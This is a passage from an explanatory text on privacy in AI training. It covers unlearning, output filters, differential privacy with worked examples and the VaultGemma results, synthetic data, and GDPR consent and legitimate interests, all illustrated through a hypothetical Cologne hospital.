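More thorough removal may be possible with more computation. In 2025 Bruce Lee and colleagues partly randomised the parameters of a copy of an unlearned model, then trained the copy to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. The copy resisted relearning about as well as a model retrained without the data, and producing it took 60–80% of the compute needed for retraining. They worked with small models, so the method's compute requirements and reliability for the largest models are uncertain.

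An unlearning method that only hides data may be enough for a chatbot on the provider's servers if users cannot realistically recover the data. It does not make a downloadable model anonymous, because anyone can retrain the model or round its parameters, which might recover the data. Borkar and colleagues found that removing one patient's data can also expose another's, so the hospital would have to test for leaks again after each removal.

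### Output filters

A filter blocks chatbot answers that contain certain information but leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The EDPB therefore accepts that it may reduce the likelihood of obtaining personal data through queries, but not the risk from someone with direct access to the model. Filters can also miss reworded answers. In 2022 Daphne Ippolito and colleagues found that a filter blocking every exact copy of training text still let through slightly altered versions.

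Blocking a name can affect everyone who shares it. In late 2024, ChatGPT stopped answering whenever it was about to write "David Mayer", which OpenAI attributed to a tool that had flagged the name by mistake. If the hospital blocked "Ahlers" to protect one patient, its doctors could no longer use the chatbot to write a letter about any patient with that name. The chatbot could also still describe the man without naming him.

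## Differential privacy as a limit on what a result reveals

Differential privacy limits how much a computation can absorb from any one person, whereas filters and unlearning try to contain personal data that a model has already absorbed. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. Under differential privacy, a result should be almost the same whether or not the computation used a particular person's data. If the Cologne hospital would probably have published the same figure without Renate Vogt's record, the figure cannot reveal much that is specific to her.

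Differential privacy requires randomness. If a hospital publishes an exact count that changes when one patient's record is included, anyone who knows all the other records can tell whether hers is in the data. The hospital therefore adds random noise to the count, so that the published number could have come from the data with or without her record.

### The definition

Let D₁ and D₂ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let A be a computation with a random element. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

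Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

- Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] is the probability that the result falls in S when the computation runs on D₁. S might be "any number above 1,200".
- ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. The number e is about 2.718, and e^ε is the largest factor by which one person's data can change a probability, leaving δ aside. The factor is 1.11 at ε = 0.1 and 2.72 at ε = 1.
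- δ (delta) is a small extra allowance. If it is zero, the factor applies without exception.

People often describe δ as the probability that something goes wrong, a shortcut that Desfontaines, in *The privacy loss random variable*, calls sometimes inaccurate. Either way, δ has to be tiny. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, describe a procedure that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's full record. It satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, because each record has only a 1/n chance of affecting the result. For a hospital with 10,000 patients, a δ of 1/10,000 would therefore permit publishing one patient's complete record. Kasiviswanathan and Smith advise keeping δ below about ε²/n.

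### A count of diabetes patients

Suppose 1,200 of the hospital's 10,000 patients have diabetes, including Vogt. The hospital adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, which gives a noise value z the probability density (ε/2)e^(−ε|z|). Values near zero are the most likely, and positive and negative values are equally likely.

Without Vogt, the true count would be 1,199. For any published number r, the ratio of the two densities is:

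e^(−ε|r − 1,200|) / e^(−ε|r − 1,199|) = e^(ε(|r − 1,199| − |r − 1,200|))

The distances from r to 1,199 and to 1,200 differ by at most 1, so the ratio never exceeds e^ε. The count therefore satisfies the definition with δ = 0.

The noise exceeds t in either direction with probability e^(−εt). At ε = 1, the published count is within 3 of the truth 95% of the time. An error of 3 hardly matters in a count of 1,200 patients, but it makes the count useless for a ward with three. At ε = 0.1, the 95% margin grows to 30.

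The scale of the noise must be proportional to the largest change one person can cause in the result. For a count, this change is 1. For the total number of days patients spent in hospital, someone who stayed 200 days would change the total by 200. The hospital could count at most 30 days per patient and use a scale of 30/ε, but this would understate the total.

People can also add the noise themselves, so that nobody has to trust the organisation collecting the answers. In an example from Desfontaines's *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, people in a drug survey each flip a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and answer yes or no according to the second flip. A drug user says yes with probability 75% and anyone else with probability 25%. The ratio is 3, so ε is about 1.1. If 400 of 1,000 people say yes, about 250 of those answers came from the second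 flip, which leaves 150 yes answers among about 500 truthful ones, or 30%. The estimated number of drug users will typically be off by about 27, whereas a trusted organisation's estimate using Laplace noise at the same ε would be off by about one.

### What epsilon means for an attacker

Take an attacker who knows every record except Stefan Ahlers's and suspects, with probability p, that Ahlers is in the dataset. When δ is zero, the result can raise that suspicion to at most:

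e^ε p / (1 − p + e^ε p)

| ε | Largest change in a probability | A 50% suspicion rises to at most | A 1% suspicion rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 times | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.39 times | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% | 60.0% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 96.8% |

OpenDP, a project that develops differential privacy software, gives ε = 1 as a rule of thumb. At ε = 8, the guarantee alone would allow an attacker to become almost certain whether a person's record is in the data. Real attackers usually do much worse than the bound allows, because few of them know every other record. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that even an ε of 8 or more was highly effective against the best membership inference attacks of the time. A developer who relies on that finding gives up the main advantage of a proof, which is that it also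 covers attacks not yet known.

Comparing products by ε alone can mislead. The same computation satisfies the definition with many pairs of ε and δ, so a developer can report a smaller ε by accepting a larger δ. A computation with ε = 6 can be less private than one with ε = 8, as Kulynych points out in *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning*. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) proposes a measure that avoids this problem. NIST, the US standards institute, issued guidelines in March 2025 to help buyers judge vendors' claims, such as a promise that nobody can ever be re-identified.

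### Outside knowledge and the privacy budget

Unlike k-anonymity, differential privacy does not require the hospital to guess which columns an intruder might know, because its bound already covers an attacker who has all the other records. As Kasiviswanathan and Smith put it, whatever else attackers know, they draw nearly the same conclusions about a person whether or not the dataset includes that person. Joining the published count to a sports club's membership list does not help the attacker either. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) states the general rule, called post-processing, that no further computation on a private result can weaken its guarantee unless it uses the original data again.

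Repeated releases weaken the protection by an amount the hospital can calculate. If it publishes two results with independent noise, each with privacy loss ε, the probabilities multiply. One person's data can then change the probability of seeing both results by a factor of at most e^ε × e^ε = e^(2ε), so the total privacy loss is 2ε. The hospital can set a limit on the total loss in advance, called a privacy budget, and stop publishing when it reaches that limit.

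A dozen overlapping tables for one ward, each with ε = 0.5, would have a total ε of 6, enough to raise a 50% suspicion to 99.75%. To keep the total at 1, the hospital would have to give each table an ε of one twelfth. Each count would then be within 36 of the true count 95% of the time, which is too inaccurate for a ward, so the hospital would do better to publish fewer tables.

The privacy budget covers only releases that satisfy the definition, so if the hospital also publishes an exact table, the guarantee does not cover what people learn from it. Privacy losses also add up when two hospitals treat the same patient and each publishes its own statistics, though neither may know how much of its budget the other has used. The proof applies to the algorithm, so errors in the code can still break the guarantee. Desfontaines reports that a new way of auditing differential privacy software uncovered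 a number of bugs.

### Training a model with limited influence

A model's parameters are also the result of a computation, so a developer can apply the same definition to training. The standard method, which Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016, repeats these steps:

1. Choose a random batch of training examples.
2. For each example, compute the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how a small change to each parameter would affect the error.
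3. Clip each gradient. If its overall length exceeds a fixed limit C, shrink the whole list until its length is C.
4. Add the clipped gradients together, and add random noise in proportion to C to every number in the total.
5. Divide by the batch size and adjust the parameters.
6. Calculate the privacy loss so far, and stop before it exceeds the budget.

Clipping limits the influence of each letter, just as counting at most 30 days limits the influence of each patient. Without it, an unusual letter could change the parameters by any amount, and no fixed level of noise would hide it. If a letter about a rare illness has a gradient eight times the limit, clipping reduces its influence to an eighth. The model therefore learns least from the cases that most need protection, which is a drawback if doctors want help with rare illnesses.

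The amount of noise depends on C, not on the number of examples, so a batch ten times larger makes the noise ten times smaller relative to the total. Private training therefore needs very large batches. Random selection also helps, because an attacker cannot know which steps used a given letter.

Clipping alone provides no differential privacy guarantee, although it may reduce memorisation. To separate the effect of clipping from that of noise, *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares models fine-tuned without protection, with clipping alone, and with both.

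### VaultGemma and the cost in accuracy

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with one billion parameters that Google trained entirely with this method and released for anyone to download. Each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 text sequences. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Google gave the model the first 50 tokens (word fragments) of about a million training passages and checked whether the model reproduced the next 50. Google found no exact or approximate copies, while every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorised some text. The test covers only one kind of extraction, but the result is what one would expect from the guarantee.

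Training with differential privacy considerably reduced the model's performance. The table compares the model with Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2. The first three tests cover school science, choosing a sensible continuation of a text, and general knowledge. The last two rows, from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), give average scores for the factual accuracy of text the models wrote.

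| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Factual accuracy, AI topics | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Factual accuracy, science topics | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

Google concluded that private training produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may come from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 training recipe rather than from privacy. The drop in general knowledge is an expected effect of private training, because a fact that appears in only a few texts looks much like a private detail.

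VaultGemma's guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 word fragments rather than people. If Ahlers appears in one sequence, an attacker's 50% suspicion that the training data included that sequence can rise to about 88%. If he appears in seven, the bound on his total influence is e^(7 × 2), or about 1.2 million, which is no real protection. Google sampled some documents up to seven times and counts each copy separately, so a single web page about him could weaken the guarantee this much.

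VaultGemma's δ is below the ε²/n that Kasiviswanathan and Smith advise, but slightly above 1/n, and they note that many of their results are meaningful only when δ is less than 1/n. The dataset contains 13 trillion word fragments, or about 12.7 billion sequences, so 1/n is about 0.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The excess is less of a concern here because the training method does not publish a random record outright, as their procedure does. The same training also satisfies the definition with a much smaller δ and a larger ε.

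### Private fine-tuning at the hospital

The hospital could fine-tune an existing model on its discharge letters with differential privacy, rather than train a whole model that way. Google warns that this leaves the original training data unprotected, but the hospital's letters were not part of that data. Starting from VaultGemma would not protect the letters unless the hospital also used differential privacy when fine-tuning it.

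The hospital would have to run the training on its own computers or those of its processor. *DP-SelFT* (2026) assumes such a setting, because an organisation that sends raw letters to a commercial model has disclosed them before any noise is added. It also notes that clipping and noise reduce the fine-tuned model's performance.

Unlike a developer that gathers text from the web, the hospital knows which letters concern the same patient. It can combine all of a patient's letters into one gradient and clip it, so the guarantee covers the patient. If it instead protected single letters with ε = 1, the bound for a patient with five letters would be 5. Protecting whole patients usually requires more noise or a limit on the number of letters per patient. Even this would not fully protect a doctor whose name appears in letters about hundreds of patients.

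### The US census

The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for detailed 2020 census tables partly because its own researchers had reconstructed records from the 2010 tables. It added no noise to the state totals that determine seats in Congress. Alabama sued to stop the method but later dropped the case, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026).

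Critics said the noise made local figures unreliable and that the threat did not justify it. Steven Ruggles, who had compared the reconstruction with guesswork, told The Center Square that the Bureau's account of the danger was "laughably exaggerated" (*Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues*, 2026).

On 4 June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned adding noise to new statistical products. The Census Bureau must now prefer coarser figures and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban covers synthetic data and the Bureau's earlier method of swapping records between areas. John Abowd, who led the adoption of differential privacy at the Bureau, told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that coarsening would "reduce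 the level of detail drastically" and that most people who draw voting districts would probably find the data unusable.

The critics have a point about small places, where a fixed amount of noise is large relative to the population. But the ban does not remove the trade-off between accuracy and privacy. Exact tables can still reveal individuals when someone subtracts one from another, and coarsening gives the Bureau no privacy budget to track whether it has published too much.

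### Synthetic data

Synthetic data consists of artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. The hospital might train a generator on its patient records and publish records of 10,000 invented patients instead. Although no row would belong to a real person, the data may not be anonymous, because a generator can memorise a rare patient's details and reproduce them under an invented code. Under the EDPB's draft, synthetic data can fail the No Inference criterion in the same way as an AI model.

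Differential privacy makes synthetic data safer if the generator itself satisfies the definition. A simple generator works in two steps:

1. Count the patients in each combination of age band, sex and diagnosis, and add Laplace noise to every count.
2. Draw artificial patients at random in proportion to the noisy counts, treating negative counts as zero.

Removing one patient changes only one of the counts, so the privacy loss for the whole table is at most a single ε. The second step uses only the noisy counts, so by the post-processing rule the hospital can produce any number of artificial patients without further privacy loss.

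The quality of the artificial data depends on how much detail the hospital wants. With nine age bands, two sexes and 30 groups of diagnoses, there are 540 combinations with an average of 18.5 patients in each, so noise of scale 1 has a limited effect on the counts. With 500 diagnoses, there are 9,000 combinations with about one patient in each, and the noise is as large as the counts. The artificial patients also reproduce only the patterns that the hospital counted. If it did not count treatments, researchers cannot use the artificial data to study how treatments affect readmission.

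A final check meant to protect patients can undo the guarantee. If the hospital deletes every artificial patient who exactly matches a real one, it uses the real records again, this time without noise. An outsider who sees that a common combination of attributes is missing from the published file can then infer that a real patient has it.

### The same comparison in the EDPB's draft

When nobody can trace an inference, the EDPB compares anonymised data produced with and without one person's records. Differential privacy makes the same comparison and sets a numerical limit on the difference.

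The draft sets no value for ε. In a footnote, the EDPB asks whether the data would lead to a "significantly different" belief about the person, on which someone could act. At ε = 0.1, a 50% suspicion can rise to at most 52.5%, which a controller could reasonably call insignificant. At ε = 8, the bound permits near-certainty, so the controller would need other evidence, such as realistic attacks that failed. For values in between, the draft leaves the controller to justify its choice.

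For its comparison, the EDPB removes everything about the person from the original data. VaultGemma's guarantee covers the removal of only one sequence, which may contain just part of the training data about a person. A controller that wants to use differential privacy as legal evidence should therefore choose all of a person's data as the unit of protection.

Differential privacy protects small groups better than the draft's comparison suggests. All three women in the hospital's generalised table have diabetes, so the neighbour would reach the same conclusion about Vogt even if her row were removed. If the hospital published only a noisy count with ε = 0.1, changing all three women's diagnoses would alter the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.3, or about 1.35, so an outsider could learn very little about the three even as a group.

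Patterns across thousands of people remain detectable despite the noise, and both approaches permit this. In an example from Kasiviswanathan and Smith, a study finds that smoking causes lung disease, and an insurer raises the premiums of a smoker called Alice. The study harms her whether or not she took part, and no useful study could avoid this. The EDPB's draft likewise permits general conclusions, such as the nurse's conclusion about a new patient with diabetes and kidney disease.

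## Consent, what makes it valid and where it fails

To rely on consent, an organisation has to ask the people the data describes, whereas it can pseudonymise or anonymise records, or add noise to a result, without contacting them. If the Cologne hospital wants its patients' consent to train the readmission model, each patient's consent is valid only if it meets several conditions.

### Two definitions

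Clause 3.4 of ISO/IEC 29100, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, defines consent as a person's "freely given, specific and informed agreement" to the processing of their data. Article 4(11) of the GDPR sets the same three conditions and also requires the person to indicate their wishes unambiguously, by a statement or a clear affirmative action.

| | ISO/IEC 29100 | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Role of consent | First of eleven principles | One of six equal legal bases |
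| Ordinary personal data | A free, specific and informed choice, with no general opt-in rule | A statement or clear affirmative action whenever the controller relies on consent |
| Sensitive or special category data | Opt-in consent, unless the law allows processing without it | Explicit consent, unless another Article 9 exception applies |
| Withdrawal | Easy and free of charge | Possible at any time, and as easy as giving consent |
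| Proof | No specific rule | The controller must be able to show that the person consented |

With an opt-in, the organisation may not process the data until the person has agreed, whereas with an opt-out it processes the data unless the person objects. ISO/IEC 29100 notes that an opt-out presumes the organisation already has the right to process the data, for example because the person has placed an order in an online shop.

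Under the GDPR, an opt-out cannot count as consent, but a company may offer one when it relies on a different legal basis. Fortune's *European users' public content and conversations will be used by Meta* (2025) reported that Meta would train AI models on Europeans' public posts and comments from 27 May 2025 unless they opted out. Meta relied on legitimate interests, so it did not need to claim that users who did nothing had agreed.

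### The pre-ticked box

The CJEU's *Planet49* (2019) concerned an online lottery with two checkboxes. Entrants had to tick the first box to take part, which allowed sponsors to send them advertising. A link led to a list of 57 companies, which entrants could reject one at a time. If they did not reject enough, the organiser would choose up to 30 itself. The organiser had already ticked the second box, which allowed it to place cookies, small files that recorded what entrants looked at on its advertising partners' websites. A Frankfurt appeal court saw no problem with the second box, because entrants would realise that they could remove the tick.

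In a case about an online lottery, the CJEU held that a pre-ticked box does not produce valid consent. Someone who leaves the tick in place may not have read the text or even noticed the box, so nobody can tell whether they agreed. Pressing the button to enter the lottery was not consent to cookies either, because consent must relate to the particular processing. The judges did not decide whether consent to advertising could be free when it was a condition of entering, because the German court had not asked.

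They reached the same result under the 1995 directive, which did not mention a "clear affirmative action", because they reasoned that an "indication" of someone's wishes implies active behaviour. The definition in ISO/IEC 29100 refers to an "agreement" instead, so an organisation could arguably comply with the standard by using a pre-ticked box for ordinary data and still break the law.

Consent to the processing of health data must be explicit. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) interpret this as requiring an express statement. A patient can give explicit consent by ticking a box marked "I consent to the processing of my data", but a box marked "It is clear to me that my data will be processed" is not enough, because it records only that the patient knows about the processing. The hospital could also obtain consent in a recorded telephone call, or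 ask the patient to reply "I agree" by email and then confirm through a link.

### Whether people can refuse

Consent is not freely given if people suffer for refusing it. The EDPB therefore considers it unlikely that employees can freely consent to most processing by their employer. A company that wants to train a model on its staff's emails can hardly rely on their consent, because they may fear that a refusal will count against them. The EDPB makes an exception where refusing has no adverse consequences at all. For example, staff can consent to being filmed at the office if those who refuse get an equivalent desk elsewhere.

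Recital 43 of the GDPR raises similar doubts about consent given to public authorities, which could affect the Cologne hospital if it is one. Patients also depend on their doctors, but the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) do not regard receiving health care as a reason in itself to doubt consent. The hospital should not rely on the consent of patients whose illness severely affects their capacity to give it. It must also ask for consent to research separately from consent to treatment unless the two are interrelated, as in a clinical trial. Since it can treat a broken leg without training a readmission model, it must give patients who refuse the same care as those who agree.

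Even freely given consent can distort a model. Suppose a hospital asks 10,000 patients, half of them over 70, for consent to train on their data, and 80% of the younger patients agree but only 40% of the older ones do. The hospital can then train on 4,000 younger and 2,000 older patients, so the over-70s make up a third of the data instead of half. If the patients who refuse also differ in other ways, such as how ill they are, the model's predictions may be worse for patients like them.

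Companies often make consent a condition of using a service. In one of the EDPB's examples, a photo-editing app works only if users let it collect their location for advertising. It does not need the location to edit photos, so the consent is invalid. The same reasoning would apply if users had to let the company train a model on their photos. The company could not defend the consent by pointing to a competitor with better terms, because the EDPB requires the company itself to offer a genuinely equivalent service.

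Whether the company may charge for that equivalent service is disputed. In a 2023 case about Meta, the CJEU accepted that a company could, if necessary, charge users who refuse unnecessary processing an appropriate fee for an alternative. Meta then offered Europeans a choice between behavioural advertising and a paid subscription. In Opinion 08/2024, the EDPB concluded that large platforms offering only these two options would not obtain valid consent in most cases. A correction to that opinion (EDPB, 2024) gives the example of a fee that effectively prevents people from choosing freely. The law firm Hunton notes that the opinion is not binding, and each offer needs its own assessment.

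The opinion concerns advertising, but a fee for keeping posts out of AI training would be even harder to justify. A user who refuses personalised adverts may reduce the income that pays for the service, whereas refusing training only removes a tiny part of a very large dataset.

### Whether "to train AI" is a purpose

Consent must cover one or more specific purposes. The EDPB endorses an earlier opinion that phrases such as "improving users' experience" and "future research" are usually too vague without more detail. "To train AI" is no more precise, because it could mean training a model that predicts hospital readmissions, sets insurance premiums or writes advertisements.

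The hospital can easily be more specific about its readmission model. It could ask patients to let it use their diagnoses, treatments and admission dates to train a model that its own nurses will use to decide whom to telephone after discharge. If it also wants to fine-tune the chatbot on patients' letters, it should ask separately, so that patients can agree to one use and refuse the other. If the chatbot's supplier wants the letters for its own products, the hospital must ask another question that names the supplier.

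The developer of a general-purpose language model has a harder task, because it can describe the data, the training and who will have access to the model, but not what millions of customers will do with it. The specificity requirement is meant to prevent uses that people did not expect when they agreed. The developer could argue that its purpose is simply to build the model and that customers are responsible for their own uses, but a purpose this wide does little to prevent unexpected uses.

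Consent can be less specific for scientific research. Recital 33 allows people to consent to an area of research when its exact purposes are not yet known, which researchers call broad consent. Under the EDPB's 2026 draft, people can consent to an area such as oncology but not to "scientific research" in general. In one example, several university hospitals ask patients for consent covering a list of medical disciplines. An ethics committee must approve each project, and the hospitals announce each one on a website and in a newsletter. They add new treatment data for five years and then have to ask for consent again.

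A commercial developer could also use broad consent, but would have to show that its work is genuinely scientific. The draft was open for comments until 25 June 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026).

### Whether anyone can foresee what a model will infer

The EDPB requires at least the following information before someone consents:

- who the controller is;
- the purpose of each operation;
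- the kind of data involved;
- the right to withdraw;
- any use of the data for fully automated decisions;
- the risks of sending the data to countries without adequate protection.

In Planet49, the CJEU held that people must be able to determine easily the consequences of their consent. ISO/IEC 29100 likewise calls for explaining the implications of agreeing or refusing.

Even the developer does not know some of the consequences of using data for AI training. A patient who agrees to the use of a discharge letter cannot know whether the model will memorise it, because that depends partly on the other letters in the dataset. They also cannot foresee that a later model will infer their age from the year they left school.

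Informed consent is still possible. People can consent to surgery without knowing how it will turn out, as long as the surgeon explains the known risks. The hospital could tell patients that the chatbot may retain details from their letters, whether tests have extracted such details, and who will be able to use the chatbot. It could not honestly promise that nobody will ever extract anything. If it planned to publish the model, it would also have to explain that it could not recall the copies.

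### Withdrawal after training

Article 7(3) of the GDPR lets people withdraw their consent at any time and requires withdrawing it to be as easy as giving it. The EDPB gives the example of a festival that gets consent with one click on its ticket site but makes people phone during office hours to withdraw it. The festival breaks the rule even though the call is free.

Suppose Renate Vogt withdraws her consent after the hospital has trained the chatbot on her letters:

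- The training remains lawful, because withdrawal does not affect what the hospital did beforehand.
- The hospital may not use her letters for further training. It must delete the training copies unless it has another purpose and legal basis for keeping them.
- The original letters stay in her treatment record, which the hospital keeps under a legal obligation.
- If the chatbot contains her personal data, the hospital must stop processing that data too, which may require retraining or unlearning.
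- If the chatbot is anonymous, the hospital may go on using it.

Vogt must not suffer for withdrawing her data from training. If the nurses use the readmission model to decide whom to telephone, they cannot leave her off the list for that reason.

The hospital cannot respond by claiming that it had a legitimate interest all along. The EDPB considers it fundamentally unfair to tell people that the processing depends on their consent while relying on another legal basis. A developer that chooses consent must therefore be able to continue without the data of anyone who withdraws it. This gives developers of large models a strong reason to look for a different basis.

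### The argument that consent cannot govern large-scale AI

Critics of consent doubt that it would protect people even if every company tried to follow these rules. Applied to AI, their argument runs as follows:

1. People do not read privacy notices, and do not have time to.
2. Those who do read them cannot judge the consequences of agreeing.
3. The design of a request influences the answer.
4. Data about people who agree reveals information about people who do not.
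5. Developers who collect text from the web never ask the people it describes.
6. Consent therefore cannot be the main protection against harmful uses of personal data in AI.

The evidence for the first premise is good. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that an American internet user would need roughly 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website they visited. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch later asked 543 students to join an invented social network. Most skipped its privacy policy, and those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read. In the terms of service, 98% missed a clause requiring them to hand over their first-born child as payment. The students may have taken less care than they would with their medical records, but the EDPB also acknowledges that people who receive too many consent requests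 stop reading them.

The American legal scholar Daniel Solove argued in 2013 that even a well-informed person cannot manage their privacy one decision at a time, because disclosures that may each be harmless can cause harm years later when somebody combines them. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum added in 2014 that better notices cannot solve this. A notice short enough to read leaves out details that matter, and a complete one is too long and technical for most people.

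Experiments with cookie banners support the third premise. In 2019 Christine Utz and colleagues varied the consent notices on a German shopping website and observed more than 80,000 visitors. More people accepted tracking when they had a simple yes-or-no choice than when they had to choose by category or company, and highlighting the "accept" button or ticking boxes in advance had a large effect. They estimated that if websites left every box unticked and asked about each purpose separately, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively agree to tracking by other companies.

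Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 British websites in 2020 and found that only 11.8% of their consent pop-ups met the minimum requirements the researchers derived from European law. In an experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while showing more detailed choices on that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The experiment was small, but its results agree with those of the German study. These effects suggest that many people who click "accept" have no firm wish to be tracked.

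Barocas and Nissenbaum call the problem in the fourth premise the "tyranny of the minority". If a few people reveal both their habits and a private fact, a company can learn how the two are connected and infer the fact about everyone else with the same habits. In 2010 Alan Mislove and colleagues found they could accurately infer some attributes of Facebook users, such as a student's course, when only 20% of users had revealed theirs. People also disclose each other's data directly. CoinGeek noted that under Meta's first plan for AI training in Europe, in 2024, users who opted out had no control over other people's photos and posts that included them. The hospital's letters also disclose data about relatives, who have not consented.

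The fifth premise describes how developers gather most of the text for large language models. Many authors are anonymous or hard to contact, and a web page may describe people who do not know it exists. The EDPB's July 2026 draft on scraping for generative AI therefore examines whether legitimate interests can justify the practice, as the law firm Reed Smith explains.

### What Meta's users wanted

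Meta could contact its users because they have accounts. The privacy organisation noyb (2025) commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 of them in Germany. Only 7% wanted Meta to use their data to train AI (10% of men and 4% of women), and 27% had not heard of the plan. About 40% of Instagram users remembered the notification in the app, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Among people aged 16 to 30, only 21% remembered hearing from Meta.

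noyb was considering a class action against Meta, so it had an interest in the result. With 1,000 respondents, the 7% is accurate to within about two percentage points if the sample was representative. But it is the share who wanted the training, which may differ from the share who would have agreed if asked. The survey also measured whether people remembered a notification, not whether they had seen one, as noyb's headline claim suggests. noyb then estimated that 68.5 million Europeans had never heard of the plan. This assumes that Germans are typical of all 274 million users, and 27% of 274 million would be 74 million.

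Despite these weaknesses, the survey makes it hard to treat silence as agreement. Objecting also took effort. PPC Land describes a study that counted eight actions to opt out on Facebook and another eight on Instagram.

### Replies to the critics

Some of these failures come from bad design, which regulators can change. With an opt-in, people who ignore the request keep their data out of training. Browser settings could also spare people from answering the same question on every website. The EDPB would accept consent through a browser only if users could choose between purposes and see which companies were asking, so a single "yes to everything" would not be valid. A general refusal is easier because it does not have to be specific. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would require websites to respect such settings.

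Better design would weaken the third premise and partly answer the first, but it would not help relatives mentioned in a letter or people whose names a developer finds on the web.

Medical researchers have tried to make consent an ongoing process. Under dynamic consent, which Jane Kaye and colleagues described in 2015, participants use a website or app to follow the research, decide about new projects and change earlier choices. This postpones decisions about future uses until the researchers know what those uses are.

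Kristin Solum Steinsbekk and colleagues argued in 2013 that frequent requests could make consent a routine click, and that broad consent with ethical review protects participants better. Repeated requests also shrink the dataset. If 90% of the remaining participants answer and agree each time, 59% are left after five projects. The EDPB allows researchers to combine the two methods by obtaining broad consent for one area and asking again only when a project falls outside it.

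Another proposal is to use an intermediary. The EDPB suggests an independent data trustee, a neutral organisation that controls researchers' access to the hospital's data. The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 also regulates services that help people manage their consent. An intermediary has time to read the terms and could negotiate for thousands of patients at once. But patients must still be able to decide for themselves, and they must trust the intermediary, whose interests may differ from theirs if the developers pay it. It also cannot represent people who never signed up.

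The remaining defence of consent is that people have a right to it, whether or not it works well. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights names it as a basis for processing personal data. A patient who signs a form without reading it could still have refused, and some patients do refuse. Abolishing that choice because most people use it badly would let officials or companies decide for everyone.

Solove accepts much of this. In 2013 he warned that replacing consent with prohibitions could be paternalistic, and in 2024 he proposed treating most consent as "murky". Murky consent would give an organisation only limited permission, and it would still have to be loyal to people, respect their reasonable expectations and avoid exposing them to unreasonable risks. Barocas and Nissenbaum also want to keep consent but support it with stronger rules. A patient can sensibly agree to an operation they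 do not fully understand because professional standards limit what a surgeon may do, but users of an online service often have no comparable assurance.

The critics' argument therefore supports the conclusion that consent is not enough by itself, but not that organisations should stop asking for it. The hospital's request to its own patients avoids several of the problems because it has one clear purpose and staff can answer questions, while a developer that scrapes the web has neither advantage.

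### Duties that consent does not remove

The GDPR already contains some of the rules the critics want. The EDPB stresses that consent does not reduce the controller's duties of fairness, necessity and proportionality, and cannot justify collecting data that is not necessary for the purpose. Under ISO/IEC 29100, the other ten principles also still apply after a person consents.

Even if all its patients agreed to the training, the hospital would still have to leave out their insurance numbers, because the model does not need them. It would also have to replace or remove names wherever the model can learn without them, let only staff who need the letters see them, and protect the letters against theft. It would have to delete the training copies once it no longer needed them, even if no patient had withdrawn consent.

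## Training AI on personal data without consent

A developer that copies text from millions of websites cannot ask everyone the text describes for consent. It still needs a legal basis, and private companies usually choose legitimate interests. The other four bases rarely apply because most of the people described have no contract with the developer, no law requires it to build a chatbot, training one does not protect anyone's vital interests, and private companies seldom perform public tasks.

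The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, a draft adopted on 7 July 2026, take the same view. People who post publicly do not thereby consent to web scraping, which is the collection of web pages with automated software. The lack of a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone, does not amount to consent from a website's users either.

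Legitimate interests are also a convenient legal basis for developers, who make the assessment themselves and can start without prior approval. An authority might disagree only two years later, when the model already exists.

### The three steps on a model trained on web pages

Suppose the company that supplies the Cologne hospital's chatbot trained its language model on two billion public web pages. They include a patients' forum where Stefan Ahlers wrote about living with HIV and a blog where his sister thanked the clinic that treats him. The company has to pass three tests.

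A legitimate interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. Most serious developers will meet this requirement. EDPB Opinion 28/2024 gives developing a conversational agent to assist users as an example. A commercial interest can also be legitimate if it is not contrary to law, as the CJEU held in 2024 in a case about a Dutch tennis association that sold its members' data to sponsors. A developer that has not yet decided what its general-purpose model is for should at least say whether the aim is commercial, public or scientific, and whether the model is for internal use.

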